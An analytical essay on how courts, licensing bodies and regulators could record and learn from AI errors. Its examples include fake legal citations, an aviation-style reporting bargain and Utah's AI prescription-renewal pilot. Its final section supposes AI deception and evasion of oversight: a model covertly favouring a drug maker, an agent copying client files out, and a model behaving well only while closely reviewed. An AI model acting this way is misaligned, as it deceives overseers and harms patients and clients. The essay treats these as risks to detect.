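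The tools and logs in fields 3 and 5 matter even more when AI acts on its own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Those logs can contain client secrets, so a court would have to keep field 5 sealed and publish only the categories. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that public reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each covers several reports.

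Someone also has to receive the forms and follow up on field 11. Without that field and the follow-up, the forms would mainly improve statistics about lawyers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing report forms partly by whether their operators share reports with the companies affected. The federal courts' Administrative Office could collect the forms from federal judges and send each developer the ones about its products. State courts and licensing bodies would need a similar arrangement.

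The form would take up some of a clerk's time, and filers could lie on it. But a judge already has to ask most of these questions, and a false answer would give the judge a separate reason for a penalty. The form's main weakness is that it depends on honest answers from people who may lose their licences.

### How aviation trades immunity for reports

Aviation regulators met the same problem in the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

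The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and can punish them. Instead of collecting safety reports itself, it pays NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes identifying details, returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and destroys the original report. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. The analysts cannot also work for the FAA or an airline.

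In return, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets the conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

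The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule if it has other evidence. A separate regulation, quoted by NASA (2021), bars the FAA from using the report itself in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

The incentive at least gets people to file reports. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from AOPA, an American pilots' association, says that pilots often file to get the waiver. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking after an alert, and the FAA agreed to correct a chart that didn't match the one controllers used. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that limits crews to essential tasks during critical parts of a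 flight.

NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The reports also cannot show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to file them. But the reports are useful for finding specific, fixable hazards, which is what developers would need from reports about AI.

Denmark offers better evidence that publicity discourages reporting. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected reporters from prosecution. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75% in reports of flight incidents.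 Because Denmark made all three changes together, the increase does not show how much the protection alone achieved.

Prosecution may have a similar effect to publicity. Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident in which nobody crashed. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Moxon reported that Dutch controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. However, FlightGlobal quoted a European official who had not seen such a fall across Europe.

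### Could the same bargain work for lawyers?

Crabill is a good candidate for such a waiver. He had apparently not meant to file fake cases, and he discovered them the next morning. If he had been able to avoid suspension by reporting the error, he would have had a strong reason to report it before the hearing. Hersh would have been a poor candidate, because a judge had sanctioned her the year before.

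But regulators could not simply copy the aviation rules. The FAA's waiver does not cover a lack of competence, and lawyers who file unchecked AI output are often charged with incompetence. A bar regulator would have to protect lawyers for an isolated failure to check, while excluding those who are generally unfit to practise.

A fake citation also needs more urgent action than a pilot's near miss, because the flight is usually over when the pilot reports it, while the citation stays in front of the judge until somebody corrects it. Any waiver for lawyers should therefore require them to tell the court and the opponent immediately, as well as file a confidential report for others to learn from. The court would know the lawyer's name, so the waiver would have to protect the lawyer mainly by promising to limit the penalty. Opponents should still be able to recover the cost of finding the error,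 so that they don't pay for someone else's mistake.

Lawyers would need clear permission to report without revealing client secrets, and physicians would need the same for patient information. NASA's removal of identifying details is a partial model, but court filings are public, and a quotation from one could identify the case within seconds.

### Whether penalties prevent errors or encourage hiding

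A penalty can make lawyers check their work before filing. After an error has happened, however, the same penalty gives them a reason to keep quiet. A lawyer who thinks only about money would hide an error when:

chance of being caught × cost if caught hiding it < cost of admitting it

Suppose admitting a fake citation costs a lawyer $3,000, while getting caught after hiding it costs $30,000. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Now suppose judges add $3,000 to the fine for the error, whether or not the lawyer admits it. The costs become $6,000 and $33,000, and hiding is cheaper if the chance is below 18%. The higher fine may prevent some errors, but it also makes hiding attractive to more lawyers. If judges instead cut the cost of admitting the error to $1,000 and left the cost of getting caught at $30,000, hiding would be cheaper only if the chance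 were below about 3%.

Judge Mooty's separate penalties for an error and its concealment come close to the second approach. So does the decision not to sanction Buchalter after it promptly admitted its fake citations. But neither decision sets a rule that lawyers can rely on when deciding whether to admit an error.

The evidence that penalties prevent AI errors is weak. Liu and colleagues note that courts have imposed harsher sanctions after finding that milder ones did not deter people. That finding rests largely on the continued appearance of new cases, which growing AI use could also explain. The decline in recorded cases during 2026 is just as ambiguous.

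When early users did not know that chatbots invent cases, penalties probably helped mainly by creating news stories that taught others about the risk. Ignorance is now a less likely explanation for such errors. Yet Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Someone who trusts a tool does not expect a penalty, so a higher fine may not change what they do.

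Evidence of concealment is easier to find, but it comes only from failed attempts. Crabill blamed an intern, Lee blamed her staff, and Harp deleted his ChatGPT account after a judge demanded the history. People also hide things to avoid embarrassment, so these cases do not show that penalties caused the concealment. The Danish and Dutch figures make it more plausible that fear of exposure or punishment reduces reporting among professionals generally.

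Researchers could test this by auditing filings in courts with different penalties and counting how many of the faulty ones lawyers corrected before anyone complained. If harsh penalties mainly improve checking, courts with harsher penalties should have fewer fake citations. If they mainly encourage hiding, lawyers there should voluntarily correct a smaller share of the fakes. A court could also try a published penalty waiver for a year and see whether corrections increase. Until someone runs these tests, the safest policy is probably a small, predictable penalty for a promptly corrected error and a much larger one for lying about it.

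### Whether disciplinary records are worth using

The best argument for using disciplinary records is that somebody has usually checked the error, whereas many incident databases rely on news reports and allegations. In *Mata*, the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that a supposed ruling was not authentic, and in *Lexos* five lawyers gave sworn accounts of their work. Sworn accounts can be false, as in Lee's case in Ontario, but an opponent or investigator can challenge them, and people can be punished for lying in them.

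Disciplinary records also capture errors that a developer may miss. A citation to a nonexistent case looks like a normal answer unless someone checks it. Even in generative AI cloud services, a more technical setting, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Because many court orders are public, outsiders can use them to check a developer's account of a failure.

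Delay is a serious objection, because a bar case can take more than a year and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Sending the form with the show-cause order would avoid much of the wait. Article 73 lets a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later. A court could do the same, marking AI use as "suspected" at first and updating the entry after its ruling. Early reporting would not help with errors that nobody notices for months.

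Secrecy is harder to overcome, because regulators promise it for good reasons. OED's private warnings might include useful AI cases, but publishing them could expose people whom the office chose not to discipline. Regulators could release yearly totals from fields 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the form without names or dates, much as Denmark's aviation authority publishes an anonymised annual report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation law as evidence that a law can require reports and still protect the people who make them. However, a small regulator with only a few AI cases a year might have to combine its figures with those of other regulators so that readers can't identify anyone.

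Disciplinary bodies also tend to blame the user. The form would collect more facts about the software, but a lawyer cannot explain why a model invented a quotation. Only the developer can compare the conversation with its logs and test whether other users are getting similar results. The developer might not reply to a notice, and outside the EU's rules for serious incidents, few laws would require a reply for an error of this kind. Publishing the date of each notice and whether the company answered would create some pressure, but it would be a much weaker remedy than a duty to investigate.

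The disciplinary system has no good way to broaden the narrow scope of its records. A better form for court orders would produce detailed reports about fake citations but almost nothing about a missed diagnosis, bad advice in a private office or a relevant case that the AI left out. Confidential reports from professionals could cover some of those errors, including ones they caught before anyone was harmed, but only if they noticed them.

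## AI systems that work without a licensed professional

Courts and regulators can investigate an AI error because a licence holder has signed the work and has to answer questions about it. Schwartz gave the court his ChatGPT history while defending himself, and Lee eventually told Ontario's regulator that she had prepared the faulty document herself. As AI systems do more of the work, fewer people can answer these questions, and they know less about what happened.

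A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI can describe what they asked for and how they checked the result. A physician who approves an AI system's prescriptions one by one can explain only why they agreed with each, and if they approve hundreds a day, they may not remember. If the physician reviews prescriptions only after they are issued, a patient may take the drug before anyone checks. When the system acts alone, investigators can question only the company, which licensing bodies usually have no power over.

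The written evidence could improve, because software can log every step, including those a person would forget. But logs help only if someone has the authority to demand them and a reason to read them.

### Litigants with no licence to lose

Self-represented litigants already use AI without a licensed professional. No professional regulator can investigate them, and they account for about 59% of the US cases that Vaquill counted in Charlotin's database. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites estimates that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party. In state courts, the share is about three-quarters of roughly 20 million cases a year.

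A judge can still fine these litigants for breaking the signing duty or even dismiss the case, as the Tenth Circuit did with Moore. Judges can also make a persistent litigant ask permission before filing again. But a fine has little effect on someone who cannot pay it, and the judge's inquiry normally ends with the lawsuit. If a self-represented litigant falsely blamed a relative, as Lee blamed her staff, no regulator would follow up and the story would probably go unchallenged.

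Courts learn little about an AI tool from cases in which people use it without a licensed professional. People with no licence to protect may be more willing to admit using AI, like the plaintiff who gave a court a report from ChatGPT-4o, but they may not know which version they used or whether it searched the web. The bar, which takes clients' complaints about lawyers, cannot discipline a chatbot, so these litigants also have no obvious place to complain about bad advice.

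Judges cannot detect some AI errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that people without lawyers often omit facts because they do not know which ones matter. It cites a 2025 experiment in which models silently filled such gaps with assumptions 41.1% of the time. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help fighting an eviction and does not mention that she signed a new lease last month. The chatbot assumes the old lease applies and writes an argument based on real cases. The tenant loses, and neither she nor the judge connects the loss to the chatbot.

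### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah is testing an AI system that could eventually renew prescriptions without a physician's approval. Its developer, Doctronic, runs a free health chatbot and sells $39 video visits with physicians. In October 2025 the company signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can help companies get temporary relief from state rules, and the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the rules for physicians. The state announced the agreement on January 6, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the program had started in December 2025.

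The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed, describes each step of a renewal. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription with Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

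In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the health law professor Michelle Mello (2026) counted 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. They include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The state later removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

Physicians gradually do less of the checking:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
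|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now leaves that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in the group have been filled and the office has given its approval.

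Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all in phase 1. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all renewal recommendations. When the system did not recommend renewal, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

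At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, including about 65 that the first physician would question and 22 that neither physician would approve. If the system acted alone, all 720 would go to pharmacies. Reviewers who sampled 5–10% of them would see one or two of the 22.

Few of those 22 might cause harm. Doctronic had rated its early disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from spring 2026. Slides from the State of Utah report that physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. But Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, though the state has started an independent review. The company's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, also said it could tune the system to approve more renewals. The phase 1 results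 would then describe a slightly different system from the one in use.

### The medical board's call for suspension

Doctronic had presented the pilot as a chance for Utah's medical board to learn about AI, and had promised to share performance results with it. Yet the board learned of the pilot only after it was live. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that decision, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

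The two state agencies refused the next day. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They described the board's role as advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

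The AI office and the board have since formed a joint working group. About seven months after the January announcement, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and there appears to be no public announcement of an extension.

Utah has approved other pilots. Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician will approve the prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system will prescribe by itself and a physician will review its decisions daily.

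### Who would record a harmful renewal

Doctronic must send the AI office a monthly report with the numbers of renewals accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, information about complaints, and a random sample of cases without patients' names. If it learns that a renewal caused harm, it must report that too, but the agreement sets no separate deadline. Under the office's stricter rules for newer pilots such as Nolla's, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and go back to full physician review.

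Suppose a hospital tells a man to stop taking apixaban after a bleeding ulcer, but nobody cancels the prescription. Weeks later he photographs his old bottle and misunderstands a question about recent illness, and Doctronic's AI renews the prescription. He bleeds again and returns to the hospital, where the staff learn that he was still taking apixaban but may not know that an AI renewed it. His pharmacist knows, because Doctronic has to label AI renewals, but may never hear about the bleeding. Doctronic has the full log but no reason to review it unless someone complains.

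Access to the man's hospital records might have prevented the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to make this access a condition of the pilot. The state's slides list improved requirements for health records among its enhancements.

Even if the man complained to the Division, a disciplinary case might fail. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the AI office tells the public that the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But in the agreement, the Division promised not to discipline a physician who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with patients or other providers. The promise probably does not cover a physician who carelessly approves a renewal in phase 1, because that physician has done more than serve as the named prescriber.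 Once the system acts alone, the promise could protect the only licence holder involved. The man could still sue, because the agreement does not limit patients' legal remedies.

### What could replace the licence holder

Naming a responsible human keeps the existing system, in which patients know whom to complain about and investigators know whom to question. In July 2026, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to push for a clinician who "meaningfully reviews" each patient's circumstances. That would preserve accountability but remove much of the saving that makes autonomous systems attractive. If the human reviews less, the regulator must either punish them for decisions they never saw or, as in Utah, agree not to punish them.

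A trial scheme with reporting duties can count the decisions that went well, which disciplinary records leave out. Utah can therefore estimate how often physicians disagree with the system, while nobody can calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database. The main objection is that the company supplies most of the figures to an office whose job includes promoting innovation. Utah says it verifies the key figures, and it plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals.

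The same approach could spread to law. In January, the AI office and a court committee discussed working together, according to minutes from the Utah State Courts (2026). The Better Utah Institute describes a bill that would let courts join the state's AI agreements.

Licensing the AI system itself would give a regulator power over its developer. The regulator could demand logs and suspend a faulty version everywhere at once, whereas suspending one physician leaves others using the same software. But a licensing exam is useful only if the candidate stays roughly the same afterwards, and developers replace their models often. The regulator would have to retest every significant update or let the licence cover a system it had never tested. Registration would be cheaper, but it would not show that any version was safe. Developers would list each version, its permitted tasks and a contact for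 complaints, so that investigators could link an error to a version.

The FDA could do some of this work in medicine if prescribing systems count as medical devices. The law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's app is one, and noted that a state cannot waive federal law. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program.

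Regulators could also sue developers for practising a profession without a licence. They would need neither a new law nor proof that any particular answer was wrong. Utah evidently took the risk of such suits seriously, because the Division agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the renewals that the pilot allows. But such a suit would not distinguish good advice from bad. A regulator that won could cut off help for tenants who cannot afford a lawyer, and the case might produce no evidence of how often the system fails. Developers could also argue that they offer general information, not professional services.

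Product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products, could produce the best technical evidence. An injured person's lawyers can demand test results and internal messages, and the developer has a financial reason to fix the fault. But as with malpractice claims, the person first has to link the harm to the software, and a settlement can keep the evidence secret. It is also unclear whether Doctronic would be responsible for its system's mistakes in the way a physician would. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said the courts had not worked that out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

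Lawsuits and named physicians both depend on someone noticing a problem. A regulator could avoid relying on that by making audits of random cases a condition of either a trial scheme or a licence.

### Finding the same fault across many users

Disciplinary bodies could still help by noticing when many professionals make the same mistake because they use the same model. Suppose a state shortens the deadline for a type of appeal from 30 days to 21, and a model keeps giving the old one. Over four months, 12 lawyers file late, but each judge sees only one careless lawyer. If the courts pooled their information, they might discover that nine of the 12 had relied on the same version of the model.

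Whether that is suspicious depends on how many lawyers use it. If a share p of the state's lawyers do, and the model has no effect on missed deadlines, the chance of finding at least nine users among the 12 is:

P(9 or more) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 9 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k lawyers from 12. If 60% of lawyers use the model, the chance is about 23%, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. If 20% use it, the chance is about 1 in 16,000. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that courts are equally likely to identify users of every model.

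The content of the errors is better evidence of a model failure than their number. If nine chat histories all contain the same outdated deadline, someone can ask the model the same question repeatedly and check whether it gives that deadline again.

| Data needed | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | The lawyers | Which of them used the same tool |
| The false statement | The lawyers' chat histories | Whether the errors are the same |
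| Share of similar lawyers using that version | The developer, or a survey | Whether popularity explains the count |
| Answers to the same question, asked 100 times | The developer or an outside tester | Whether the model still makes the error, and how often |

Courts rarely collect the first two kinds of data and have no routine way to get the others. With this data, they could warn other lawyers before more clients lost their appeals.

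Disciplinary bodies could also learn how human oversight fails. A regulator investigating a physician who approved a harmful AI prescription could ask how many other prescriptions the physician approved that hour and which records they opened. In its letter, Public Citizen warns that physicians may rubber-stamp AI output under pressure to work quickly, and asks boards to require records of when clinicians override it. Such investigations would help anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard for more capable systems.

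### Deceptive and covert behaviour

Disciplinary bodies are poorly placed to notice deceptive behaviour, in which a model misleads people to achieve some goal rather than by mistake. ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* was real, and Mitchell's AI tool told him that his invented quotations were verbatim. A case record can show that both answers were false, but not why the models gave them. Finding out would require researchers to examine the models' internal workings or test them under many conditions, and a judge can punish the person who signed without that evidence.

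Covert behaviour may also never trigger a complaint. A prescribing model could slightly favour one company's drug whenever two would work equally well. Each prescription would pass a physician's review, and only a comparison of thousands would reveal the pattern. An AI agent could also copy a client's files to an outside server while producing flawless legal work.

A model might also behave differently when people are checking it. It could follow the guidelines in phase 1 of a trial like Utah's, when a physician reviews every decision, and depart from them in phase 3, when physicians review few decisions. Nothing suggests that Doctronic's system does this, but good results from phase 1 could not rule it out.
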